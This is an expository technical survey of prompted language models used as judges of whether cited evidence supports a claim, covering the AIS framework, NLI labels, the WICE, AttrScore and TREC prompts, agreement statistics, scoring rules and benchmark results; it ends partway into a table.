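# Prompted language models as judges of whether evidence supports a claim

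## Checking a claim against its source as an inference task

A language model that answers questions with citations can cite a page that does not support its answer. Finding such cases is a separate task, in which a person or model decides whether a source text (the *evidence*) supports a statement (the *claim*). Researchers first gave this task to paid annotators, and then to classifiers trained for it. From 2023 they also gave it to general-purpose chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which receive the claim, the evidence and a written instruction, and return a label. A model in this role is a *judge*. *Attribution* is the relation between a claim and a source that is supposed to support it.

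Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, illustrate the task with a question about Germany's unemployment rate in 2020. The answer is 4.31%, but the page it cites gives 3.81% for that year. The judge receives the question, the answer and the cited passage, and is instructed to verify whether the passage can support the answer. The instruction also defines two kinds of failure, in which the answer contradicts the passage or the passage does not contain enough information. The correct label here is a contradiction, and it would still be correct if 4.31% turned out to be the better estimate, because the label describes only how the answer relates to the cited passage.

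### Support, truth and usefulness

A claim can be true, be supported by a given source, or answer the user's question, and any one of these can hold without the other two.

Work on attribution deliberately leaves aside whether a claim is true. A false claim copied faithfully from an unreliable website is therefore attributable, and a true claim is not if the link beside it is irrelevant. *TRUE* (2022), a survey of automatic methods for detecting factual inconsistency, counts a text as consistent if it is faithful to its source, even if the source is wrong, because judgements of real-world truth vary with a person's knowledge, values and beliefs. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, make the same distinction for a practical reason. When a citation supports a claim, readers can open the source and decide for themselves whether to trust it.

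In practice, citation support can fall sharply while correctness barely changes. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark that scores correctness and citation quality separately. When GPT-3.5 answered ambiguous factual questions from five retrieved passages, its answers contained 40.4% of the correct short answers, and by an automatic check the citations fully supported 73.6% of its statements. When it answered from memory and a retrieval program added citations afterwards, its answers still contained 38.3% of the correct short answers, but the citations fully supported only 26.7% of its statements.

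Usefulness is also separate from citation accuracy, and the two can even be negatively correlated. Liu and colleagues had annotators rate four commercial search engines that write their own answers. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5% supported their statements) and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6%) and the highest rating. The correlation across the four engines was −0.96, though that is only four data points. The likely cause is copying from sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced statements about biological evolution, which its citations supported but which did not answer the question.

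### The "according to" test

Both Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues take their notion of support from the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) define formally in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Let *s* be a sentence that a reader can understand on its own once the time of reading is fixed, and let *P* be the passages given as its source. Then *s* is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

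A source can support a claim that it doesn't state if the claim follows by simple inference. Suppose *P* is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The claim is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but it is fair to say "according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25", since anyone can calculate his age from the two dates.

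Many sentences depend on context for their meaning. A reply in a conversation might be only "he was 25 years old", so the test applies to a full paraphrase of what the reply means in context. If no clear paraphrase exists, the reply is uninterpretable and the test stops there. Rashkin and colleagues turned this into two steps for annotators. Annotators first decide whether they understand the output without seeing the source, because those who can see it tend to fill in what the output leaves unclear. They then see the source and decide whether it supports *all* of the information in the output, answering "no" if even one detail is unsupported.

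The weak point of the definition is that it relies on an idealised generic hearer, while real annotators differ in background knowledge and strictness. For example, a page might list running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. It supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes only for a reader who knows that these films make up the trilogy and takes the claim to be about the theatrical editions. In a case from the annotated data, the response named John Mayer as the founder of a charity, but the matching sentence on the page gave the founder's name only as "mayer". The annotators accepted the response as attributable, but two expert raters did not. A prompted judge has the same problem, because its instruction must either specify how much a reader may add to the evidence or leave that open.

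### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

The "according to" test closely resembles natural language inference (NLI), an older problem in computational linguistics. The task in NLI is to decide whether one text (the *premise*) entails another (the *hypothesis*), contradicts it, or leaves it open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced 570,152 labelled sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as earlier collections of the kind. Workers were given a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and asked to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

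| NLI label | Example hypothesis | Meaning in a citation check |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are animals outdoors." | The evidence supports the claim |
| Neutral | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | The evidence does not settle the claim |
| Contradiction | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | The evidence conflicts with the claim |

To turn a citation check into an NLI problem, researchers make the evidence the premise and the claim the hypothesis. The order matters because "two dogs are running through a field" entails "there are animals outdoors", but the reverse is not true. Similarly, a page can support a claim that is vaguer than the page itself, but not one that is more detailed. Yue and colleagues give an example of the neutral case, where the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. An answer gives the highest state petrol price in the US as $6.34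 a gallon, in California, while the cited passage contains only a national average and the information that the price exceeds $5 in ten states.

Many studies merge neutral and contradiction into a single negative label. *TRUE* did this to bring 11 datasets into one format, arguing that a yes-or-no label suits the practical job of filtering out unfaithful text. The merged label doesn't show whether the evidence contradicts the claim or is merely insufficient to support it. Other studies instead grade the degree of support, with a middle label for partial support.

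Natural language inference (NLI) is an imperfect fit for citation checking. The premises in Bowman and colleagues' dataset average 14 words, whereas a citation may point to an entire web page. It can also be unclear whether two sentences describe the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. In dialogue, *TRUE* found that trained NLI models may mark a reply as inconsistent because of a remark such as "I've never heard of stamps", which makes no factual claim for a source to support.

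People don't always agree on the labels, even for short captions. Five annotators were unanimous on 58% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked, and at least three of the five agreed on 98%. Agreement was lowest for the neutral label.

### Annotators and trained classifiers

Human annotation was the standard method before automatic checks, which are still measured against it, but it is slow. Liu and colleagues paid $1.00 for each answer with citations, which took an annotator about four minutes. Rashkin and colleagues used five annotators per item. Once trained, each needed an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer and 264 seconds for a news summary, so one summary took about 22 minutes of work in total. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, also used five raters and took their majority vote, and because of the cost they limited human rating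 to 1,000 questions.

The cheaper alternative was an entailment classifier, a model trained on labelled NLI or fact-checking data. Bohnet and colleagues used a version of T5, a Google language model, with 11 billion parameters and further training on six such datasets. It takes the evidence as premise and the question with its answer as hypothesis, and returns a score between 0 and 1. They counted an answer as attributable if it scored 0.5 or more. This measure, which they took from earlier work, is called AutoAIS. Gao and colleagues used the same family of classifier, under the name TRUE, in ALCE. They joined all the passages cited for a sentence into one premise and tested whether it entailed the sentence. They then counted a citation as irrelevant if it could not support the sentence alone and the remaining citations still could.

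These classifiers worked well enough to become standard tools, but they had limits. *TRUE* tested a closely related 11-billion-parameter classifier and found that it and the other leading methods lost accuracy once the source text exceeded about 200 words. *ALiiCE* (2024), a later citation benchmark, describes a case where the joined passages were longer than the classifier's maximum input, so part of the evidence could be cut off. A yes-or-no output also cannot express partial support, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for irrelevant citations overlooks it. Changing the labels requires collecting or converting training data and retraining the classifier.

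### Judging from instructions

A general-purpose model needs no training for this task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, established the terms for two ways of prompting such a model. In *zero-shot* prompting, the model receives only an instruction in ordinary language. In *few-shot* prompting, it also receives some worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in that paper and often just a handful in later work. Neither method changes the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning updates them using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

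NLI was one of GPT-3's weaknesses. On a three-label NLI test designed to be difficult, all the smaller versions of the model scored about 33%, no better than guessing, even with examples in the prompt. The largest version closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best trained system on the test's final round, but it was still not good enough to replace a trained entailment classifier.

Chat models changed this. Their developers trained them further on human feedback, which, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), particularly improves zero-shot ability. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) put the NLI question to ChatGPT directly, asking whether a summary was consistent with its document, yes or no. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another also asked the model to think step by step. *Identifying Factual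 Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 with zero-shot prompts matched or exceeded strong specialised detectors.

With a prompted judge, a researcher can change the label set by rewriting a sentence, ask for reasons, or drop labels altogether. The zero-shot prompts in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) ask a model to list and briefly describe every fact in a summary that cannot be verified from the original text, which is information an entailment score cannot express. But the prompt must now define support, which training data used to do, and Brown and colleagues point out that an instruction without examples can be ambiguous even to a person. Some researchers still prefer people for the final measurement. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), for example, describes AutoAIS and Yue and colleagues'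 method but relies on human labels.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test whether a judge can replace human annotators by giving both the same items and comparing their labels. Suppose a human labels 90 out of 100 claims "supported".

| | Human: supported | Human: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: supported** | 88 | 8 |
| **Judge: not supported** | 2 | 2 |

The judge makes eight errors of *false support*, where it accepts a claim that the human rejects, and two of *missed support*, where it rejects a claim that the human accepts. A second set has 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims, and the judge makes five errors of each type on it. Accuracy is 90% on both sets, but most of the other statistics differ sharply. Precision, recall and F1 below are for the label "not supported".

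| Statistic | Calculation | Reading | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or exact agreement | Matching labels ÷ all items | How often judge and human agree | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | Correct uses of the label ÷ all the judge's uses of it | How far to trust the judge's alarms | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall | Correct uses of the label ÷ all the human's uses of it | How many bad citations the judge catches | 0.20 | 0.90 |
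| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | High only if precision and recall are both high | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | Plain average of the F1 scores of all labels | Performance when rare labels count as much as common ones | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) | Agreement beyond chance: 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level | 0.24 | 0.80 |

In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. In the first set, the judge labels 96% of items "supported" and the human labels 90%. By chance, they would agree on "supported" in 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4% of cases and on "not supported" in 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%, so pₑ is 0.868. The observed agreement of 0.90 is only slightly higher, and kappa is 0.032 ÷ 0.132, or 0.24. In the second set, pₑ is only 0.50. A judge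 that labelled every claim "supported" would also reach 90% accuracy on the first set, but it would miss every unsupported claim and its kappa would be zero.

Precision and recall have another meaning in this literature. Liu and colleagues define *citation recall* as the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations, and *citation precision* as the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. Both measure the system that wrote the answer, whereas the precision and recall in the table measure the judge.

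Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even when some labels are missing. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Rashkin and colleagues' data include a real example of the pattern in the invented table. When annotators judged whether conversational answers were interpretable, pairs of them agreed 96% of the time on one dataset and 93% on another, but alpha was 0.91 on the first and only 0.60 on the second. Alpha was lower on the second probably because almost every answer in it was interpretable, which made agreement by chance more likely.

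All of these figures are measured against human labels, which are sometimes wrong. *TRUE* re-examined 80 items that all three of its best automatic methods had misclassified and found that the human label was wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 items, it was wrong in 10. Counting every disagreement with annotators as a judge's error therefore somewhat overstates its errors, especially on difficult items.

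When the aim is only to rank systems by how well they cite, Kendall's tau can measure how closely the judge's ranking matches the human one. It is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. With four systems there are six pairs, so one reversed pair gives (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. A judge can rank systems well and still mislabel many claims, because finding support where there is none and missing real support can cancel out in a system's average. For example, Bohnet and colleagues found that AutoAIS scores for whole systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with human scores, but the correlation for individual questions was much lower and varied from system to system. They therefore recommend AutoAIS for comparing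 systems during development and warn against reading much into a single score.

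## The prompts, the output formats and the labels

The statistics above all compare labels, so what they measure depends on which labels a judge can choose from and how its prompt explains them. Three published prompts show the main designs. In one, the judge writes an explanation and then a label. In another, it writes the label first, and in the third, it writes only a label.

### Explanation first: the WICE prompt

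*WICE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses sentences from Wikipedia as claims and the web articles those sentences cite as evidence. The dataset is mainly for training and testing entailment classifiers, but the paper also tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

The prompt opens with the task of evaluating whether a snippet of an article supports a claim. The model must give its explanation before choosing "supported", "partially_supported" or "not_supported". Three worked examples follow, then the new claim with its evidence. All of this is in XML, which uses named tags to mark where each piece of text begins and ends. Each evidence sentence has its own numbered tag, so an explanation can refer to sentences by number.

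In the paper's example, the claim is that Richard Amardi was selected on August 22, 2017 to play for Canada's senior men's team at a basketball tournament in Argentina. The model explanation cites sentence 41, which says the final roster was announced on August 22, and sentence 77, which lists Amardi on it. The answer is "supported". This teaches the judge to combine sentences that are far apart. It also teaches some leniency, because a team may select its players before the day it announces its roster.

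The instruction does not define the three labels. A judge has to infer the boundary between "partially supported" and "not supported" from the label names and three examples.

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The label can therefore depend on the explanation only if the model writes the explanation first. Controlled comparisons are needed to tell whether this order makes labels more accurate.

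Kamoi and colleagues chose XML to make the replies easy to process. A program reads only the text between the answer tags, so the words "not supported" in the explanation do not affect the label. However, a reply with broken tags may yield no label.

A WICE claim comes with about 120 evidence sentences on average, but the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the judge excerpts of about 256 tokens. Where annotators had found supporting sentences, the excerpt contained them, plus randomly chosen sentences from the same article as padding. The results therefore measure how well a judge reads evidence that someone has already found. The scoring also reduced the judge's three labels to "supported" or not.

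### Label first: the AttrScore prompt

AttrScore is an evaluation framework by Yue and colleagues. Its main prompt gives the model the role of an "Attribution Validator" and offers three labels. *Attributable* means that the source supports the claim. *Contradictory* means that a reader can infer that the answer conflicts with a fact in the source, and *extrapolatory* means that a reader cannot infer from the source whether the answer is correct. The prompt defines only the two error labels. For attributable claims, the judge is only instructed to verify whether the context "can support the claim".

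The zero-shot prompt contains only this instruction, which doesn't set the order of the label and the reasons. The few-shot prompt adds three examples, one for each label. The answer in each example gives the label first, then a sentence or two of explanation.

| Claim in the example | What the evidence contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The writer of the opera *Mazeppa* was born in 1840 | The opera is by Tchaikovsky, born in 1840, with a libretto by Victor Burenin | Attributable |
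| A museum's city is in the southeast of Buenos Aires Province | The city is in the east of the province | Contradictory |
| The mother of Louis Joseph de Frances was born in 1755 | People with similar names, but not this one | Extrapolatory |

The first two labels are disputable. The first is correct only if the "writer" of an opera is its composer and not its librettist. In the second, a city in the southeast of a province could also fairly be described as in the east, in which case the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The WICE example leans towards leniency, while this one leans towards strictness. With only one example per label, a single disputable case could strongly influence how strict a judge is.

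Yue and colleagues also wrote three shorter prompts that use the terms of related tasks. The fact-checking prompt uses the labels "Supported", "Refuted" and "Not Enough Information", the NLI prompt uses "Entailment", "Contradiction" and "Neutral", and the prompt for errors in summaries uses "Support", "Contradicts" and "Not Enough Information". None of these prompts defines its labels. The main results for prompted models are averages over all four prompts, so they do not measure the Attribution Validator prompt alone.

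When a model returned a label with an explanation, the researchers extracted the label with a regular expression, a search pattern for text. Putting the label first makes this simpler, because the pattern can stop at the first match. A search of the whole reply could also match a word in the explanation. For instance, the explanation in the third example contains the word "contradicts", in a statement that nothing in the reference contradicts the answer, and "Contradicts" is a label in the summary version.

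In the printed guidelines for human annotation, the definitions of "extrapolatory" and "contradictory" are swapped, although the worked examples beneath them use both labels correctly. This is probably a slip that had little effect on the data, since the researchers annotated the examples themselves. But anyone who copied those definitions into a prompt would reverse two of the three labels.

### Label only: the TREC prompt

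The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides trained assessors for it. In 2024 it included a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves passages and writes an answer that cites them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

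Their prompt warns that answers may read fluently and still contain slight inaccuracies. It recommends the "according to" test and defines three labels:

- *Full support*: the citation supports all of the information in the statement.
- *Partial support*: the citation backs some of the information, while the rest is missing from it.
- *No support*: nothing in the statement has backing in the citation.

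The model should use its best judgment if unsure, and must reply with one of the three labels "with no additional information". The rest of the prompt is the answer sentence and one cited passage, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. The researchers had also tried showing GPT-4o several passages at once, but their informal impression was that it did better with one.

A valid reply is one of three fixed phrases, so parsing is almost trivial. But the label alone doesn't explain why the judge and the assessor disagreed. For example, "Partial Support" doesn't show which part of the sentence the judge found unsupported.

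Much of the TREC prompt's wording comes from the guidelines that Liu and colleagues wrote for human annotators in 2023. Those annotators had six options, including one for inaccessible articles, one for incomprehensible statements and one for citations that both support and refute the statement. They also had to copy out the shortest set of sentences that justified a judgment of full or partial support. The TREC prompt omits these three options and the copying requirement.

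It also leaves out the context. GPT-4o received the sentence by itself, whereas Liu and colleagues told annotators to read the question and the whole response to establish what a statement means before checking it. One answer about Taylor Swift contains the sentence "This relationship inspired her song 'Dear John,' reflecting her emotional turmoil." The previous sentence shows that the relationship was with John Mayer, but the judge had to gather this from the cited passage, which made it clear. In other cases, a judge may fill the gap with whatever is in the passage. Rashkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by having annotators read the output before the source.

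The NIST assessors' definition of partial support differed slightly from the one in GPT-4o's prompt. In the assessors' definition, other parts of the sentence "are not supported", while in the prompt they "are missing". The difference matters when a passage confirms half of a sentence and contradicts the other half, because the contradicted half is not supported but isn't exactly missing.

| | WICE | AttrScore | TREC 2024 |
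|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to check | One claim or subclaim | A sentence, or a question with its answer | One answer sentence |
| Form of the evidence | Numbered sentences | Plain text | One passage |
| Worked examples | Three | None or three | None |
| Definitions of labels | None | Two error types | All three labels |
| Reply | Explanation, then label | Label, then reason (in the examples) | Label |
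| How a program finds the label | Reads the answer tag | Searches with a pattern | Matches a fixed phrase |

Label-only prompts are still in use. *The RAT* (2026) contains two for the related tasks of judging whether retrieved documents are sufficient to answer a question and whether an answer is relevant to the question. Both instruct the model to analyse the documents and reply "Yes" or "No" without explanation. If the model writes only this reply, it cannot write out the requested analysis.

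Many newer models work through a problem in a separate stretch of text before the final reply. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three labels with a new judge, GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI reasoning model with openly available weights. Even when such a judge replies with only a label, it may have written a long analysis first.

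### What each set of labels leaves out

The simplest set has two labels, supported and not supported, and is used in both the AIS test and the AutoAIS classifier. Liu and colleagues extended it by grading how much of a statement the source supports, and WICE and TREC use similar scales. Yue and colleagues extended it by distinguishing the ways support can fail, which they presented as a departure from the graded scale. They argued that knowing whether an error is a contradiction or an unsupported addition helps users judge a system and developers correct it.

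Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, included both partial support and contradiction in their benchmark, CAQA. Its four categories are supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. By their count, four of eight earlier test sets had two labels, two added partial support and two added contradiction, but none had both.

The sets correspond roughly as follows.

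| What the evidence does | Two labels | Support scale (WICE, TREC) | Error types (AttrScore) | CAQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs the whole claim | Supported | Full support | Attributable | Supportive |
| Backs part, is silent on the rest | Not supported | Partial support | Extrapolatory | Partially supportive |
| Backs part, contradicts the rest | Not supported | Partial support | Contradictory | Contradictory |
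| Backs nothing and does not conflict | Not supported | No support | Extrapolatory | Irrelevant |
| Backs nothing and conflicts | Not supported | No support | Contradictory | Contradictory |

The third row involves some interpretation. Yue and colleagues treat their categories as mutually exclusive, though they acknowledge that the categories can overlap in complex cases, which they consider very rare. The TREC prompt does not cover contradiction, so its column follows the original definitions by Liu and colleagues, who place contradicted information under partial or no support.

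The support scale therefore does not distinguish contradiction from irrelevance. Suppose an answer consists only of a figure for German unemployment. A judge using the scale would return "no support" whether the cited page gave a different figure or was about gardening, but only the different figure would give the reader a reason to think that the answer is wrong.

Labels based on error types don't separate partial support from no support. In an example from CAQA, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The cited text confirms that Ledger stars in the film but doesn't name his role. This counts as partial support on the support scale but as extrapolatory under AttrScore, which would give the same label to a page about an unrelated actor. Kamoi and colleagues object to this kind of merging. They point out that a typical NLI dataset would label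 both partially supported and unsupported claims as neutral, which is of little use to someone building a system to verify facts.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses. Repairing an answer requires knowing whether a detail is wrong or merely lacks a source, while measuring how much of an answer readers can verify requires the degree of support.

CAQA's four labels still don't show how much of an answer conflicts with its source, because "contradictory" covers both an answer that is entirely wrong and one with a single wrong detail. The label can also be disputable. In one example, the answer states that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons*, and the citation names Arnold Leibovit as director of *The Puppetoon Movie*. CAQA labels this "contradictory", but the two statements conflict only if both titles refer to the same work.

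The label names are a further difficulty. The CAQA prompts use the name "Insufficient" for the partially supportive category. The prompts for GPT models define this as a citation that gives partial backing but lacks essential details. Most of the other models received only the four category names, because Hu and colleagues found that longer explanations often made those models perform worse. Without a definition, "insufficient" could equally describe evidence that gives the claim no support, which is close to what AttrScore calls extrapolatory. Some of the confusion between partial support and other categories may therefore come from the label's name rather than from misreading the evidence.

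Researchers can merge detailed labels into broader ones, but they cannot recover a distinction that annotators never recorded. Yue and colleagues had this problem when they converted older datasets into training data for classifiers. One collection of summaries had only the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and they changed every "incorrect" to "extrapolatory", although a summary can be incorrect because it contradicts its source. They also changed "mixture" to "extrapolatory" in a collection of health claims. Another dataset separated unsupported statements that were factual from those that were not, and they labeled the non-factual ones "contradictory". This makes the label depend partly on whether a statement is true, when it should describe only the relation between claim and source.

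### From subclaims to a claim

Partial support is common when claims are whole sentences, since a sentence can contain several facts. Kamoi and colleagues therefore divided each claim before annotation. They gave GPT-3.5 six worked examples and the instruction to segment a sentence into individual facts. One Wikipedia sentence about transport in Montreal became two subclaims:

1. The Société de transport de Montréal (STM) 747 Shuttle Bus replaced the "Aerobus".
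2. The "Aerobus" was privately operated by Groupe La Québécoise.

The cited article reports that the 747 Express bus replaces "La Québécoise's Aérobus shuttle service". The first subclaim has the label "supported". The second subclaim has the label "partially supported", because the article connects the Aerobus with La Québécoise but doesn't confirm the words "privately" and "Groupe".

When annotators found that a subclaim was not fully supported, they highlighted the words that lacked support. If they highlighted every word, the label was "not supported". Otherwise, it was "partially supported". This standard was strict, because a single unconfirmed word, even part of a company's name, was enough to prevent full support.

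The label for the whole claim follows from a rule:

- If all subclaims are supported, the claim is *supported*.
- If all subclaims are not supported, the claim is *not supported*.
- In every other case, the claim is *partially supported*.

The Aerobus claim has one supported and one partially supported subclaim, so it is partially supported. The rule would give the same label to a claim with five supported subclaims and one unsupported, or the reverse. "Partially supported" therefore covers almost everything between full support and none, which is visible in the development set, a portion of the data that researchers use for tuning and analysis.

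| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Subclaims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

Both rows describe the same annotations. Dividing the claims into subclaims cuts the share of partial labels by two thirds and raises the shares of fully supported and unsupported labels. Claims have 3.0 subclaims on average. If support for each subclaim were independent, a claim with three subclaims would be fully supported about 17% of the time (0.558³). The actual share is 33.0%, which suggests that a source that supports one part of a claim is more likely to support the others.

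These shares are a poor measure of the quality of Wikipedia's citations in general, because Kamoi and colleagues deliberately selected harder claims. They left out claims that produced only one subclaim or more than six. They also removed claims for which an existing classifier had marked every subclaim as entailed, which eliminated 45% of the claims remaining in the development set at that point. They assigned the label "partially supported" even without a majority among the five annotators if two had chosen it and two had chosen "not supported". In most other cases without a majority, they removed the whole claim.

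Dividing claims into subclaims introduces errors. Crowd workers checked the subclaims for 700 claims and found that 92.3% of the claims kept all their information and that 97.7% of the subclaims were faithful to the original sentence. The researchers corrected the mistakes in the development and test sets, but in a study that divides claims automatically, such mistakes remain unless someone checks for them. A correct subclaim can also be hard to judge in isolation. For example, one sentence about the Statue of Liberty yields the subclaim "She walks forward", in which "she" is unclear without context.

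Hu and colleagues used a different rule for combining labels in one of their experiments, in which a model divided an answer into simple facts and labelled each as supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. One contradicted fact makes the whole answer contradictory. An answer counts as partially supportive only if the evidence backs at least one fact and contradicts none. Suppose the Montreal article had named a different company as the operator of the Aerobus. The claim would still be partially supported under the WICE rule, since the evidence backs the first subclaim, but it would be contradictory under the CAQA rule.

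### From labels to scores

To compare systems, researchers have to turn labels into numbers, and the main decision is how much partial support is worth. Thakur and colleagues give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. They then calculate two averages:

- *Weighted precision* is the sum of the weights divided by the number of citations judged.
- *Weighted recall* is the sum of the weights divided by the number of sentences in the answer.

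Their example is an answer with three sentences. The passage cited for the first partially supports it, the passage cited for the second fully supports it, and the third sentence has no citation.

Weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75

Weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.50

A sentence without a citation automatically counts as having no support. Such a sentence lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged, because there is no citation to judge. If partial support counted as failure, the same answer would score 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 for precision and 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 for recall.

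To save money, the TREC organisers had only the first citation of each sentence judged. Precision and recall therefore differ only when some sentences have no citation. One system in the 2024 track scored 0.698 for precision and 0.445 for recall, which implies that roughly a third of its sentences had no citation. Under this design, adding four irrelevant links after a good one does not lower a system's precision.

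The half weight is a convention. An answer with two partially supported sentences scores the same as an answer with one fully supported sentence and one whose citation doesn't support it at all. A partially supported sentence also gets the same weight however much of it the source supports.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, used in a track on multilingual report writing. Assessors chose among three labels, but a sentence counted as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it. Partial support earned no credit because that label doesn't show which information is missing. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini supplied labels where there were no human ones.

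Liu and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by also asking annotators whether all of a statement's citations together fully support it. In their example, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Each page supports only half of the sentence, but together they support all of it. Citations that give only partial support count as correct when they fully support the statement together and none of the statement's citations does so alone.

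| Scoring rule | Treatment of the cycling sentence | Precision or support score |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Both citations count, since together they give full support | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Thakur and colleagues | Only the first citation is judged, and it gives partial support | 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 |
| Lawrie and colleagues | Neither citation gives full support alone | 0 |

A carefully cited sentence can receive full marks, half marks or none depending on a study's scoring rules, even if every annotator and judge agrees on the labels. Scores from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable.

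The effect of the choice of unit on the score depends on the weight given to partial support. If only full support counts, the score on the WICE development set is 33.0% by claim and 55.8% by subclaim. With half credit for partial support, the figures are 60.4% and 64.9%. The gap shrinks from 22.8 to 4.5 percentage points because half credit already gives a partly supported claim some of the credit that its subclaims would earn separately.

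The scoring rule also determines which of a judge's errors affect the result. If a judge chooses "partial support" where a human chose "no support", the weighted score for that citation rises from 0 to 0.5, but the strict score stays at 0. If it chooses "full support" where a human chose "partial support", the weighted score rises by 0.5 and the strict score by 1.

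## Tests against labelled benchmarks

A benchmark score measures a judge's agreement with labels that people assigned. Scores for prompted judges range from 32% to above 90%. Part of that range reflects progress from GPT-3.5 to later models, but much of it comes from the choice of claims, evidence and labels.

### WICE: 100 claims with the evidence supplied

Kamoi and colleagues had each item in the development and test sets labelled by five crowd workers who had passed a qualification task. Krippendorff's alpha on the development set was 0.62, so individual workers disagreed fairly often, although a majority of five should be more reliable than one worker. The claims are harder than those in older fact-checking datasets. Of 50 claims the researchers examined, 68% required some inference about the situation described, compared with 24% in FEVER and 8% in VitaminC.

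GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 labelled only the first 100 claims and the first 100 subclaims of the test set because GPT-4 was costly to run. Both judges read short excerpts that already contained any known supporting sentences, and the scoring distinguished only "supported" from "not supported".

The researchers compared the prompted models with two versions of T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter entailment classifier. One was trained on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult NLI examples, and the other on ANLI and WICE. The human scores come from 50 randomly selected test claims that the researchers labelled themselves. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions.

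| | Claims: accuracy | Claims: F1 | Subclaims: accuracy | Subclaims: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% (24–42) | 39.3 | 73.3% (64–81) | 73.3 |
| GPT-4 | 77% (68–84) | 61.0 | 92% (85–96) | 91.1 |
| T5-3B (ANLI) | 74% (65–82) | 61.8 | 85% (77–91) | 83.9 |
| T5-3B (ANLI and WICE) | 88% (80–93) | 77.8 | 89% (81–94) | 88.7 |
| Human | 92% (81–97) | 83.3 | 94.4% | 94.4 |

An accuracy of 73.3% is impossible with 100 items. The F1 score fits 73 correct answers, so the extra 0.3 is probably a slip.

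Accuracy and F1 together show roughly what kind of errors the judges made. F1 for the label "supported" equals 2a ÷ (2a + e), where a is the number of supported claims that the judge accepted and e is its total number of errors. GPT-4 made 23 errors on claims and had an F1 of 0.61, which gives a = 18. Its other 59 correct answers must be rejections of unsupported claims.

The same calculation for the other models narrows down how many claims were truly supported. GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 22 claims, so at least 22 were supported. The classifier trained on WICE correctly rejected 67, so at most 33 were supported. These limits give a range for each type of error.

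| | Correctly accepted | Correctly rejected | False support | Missed support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
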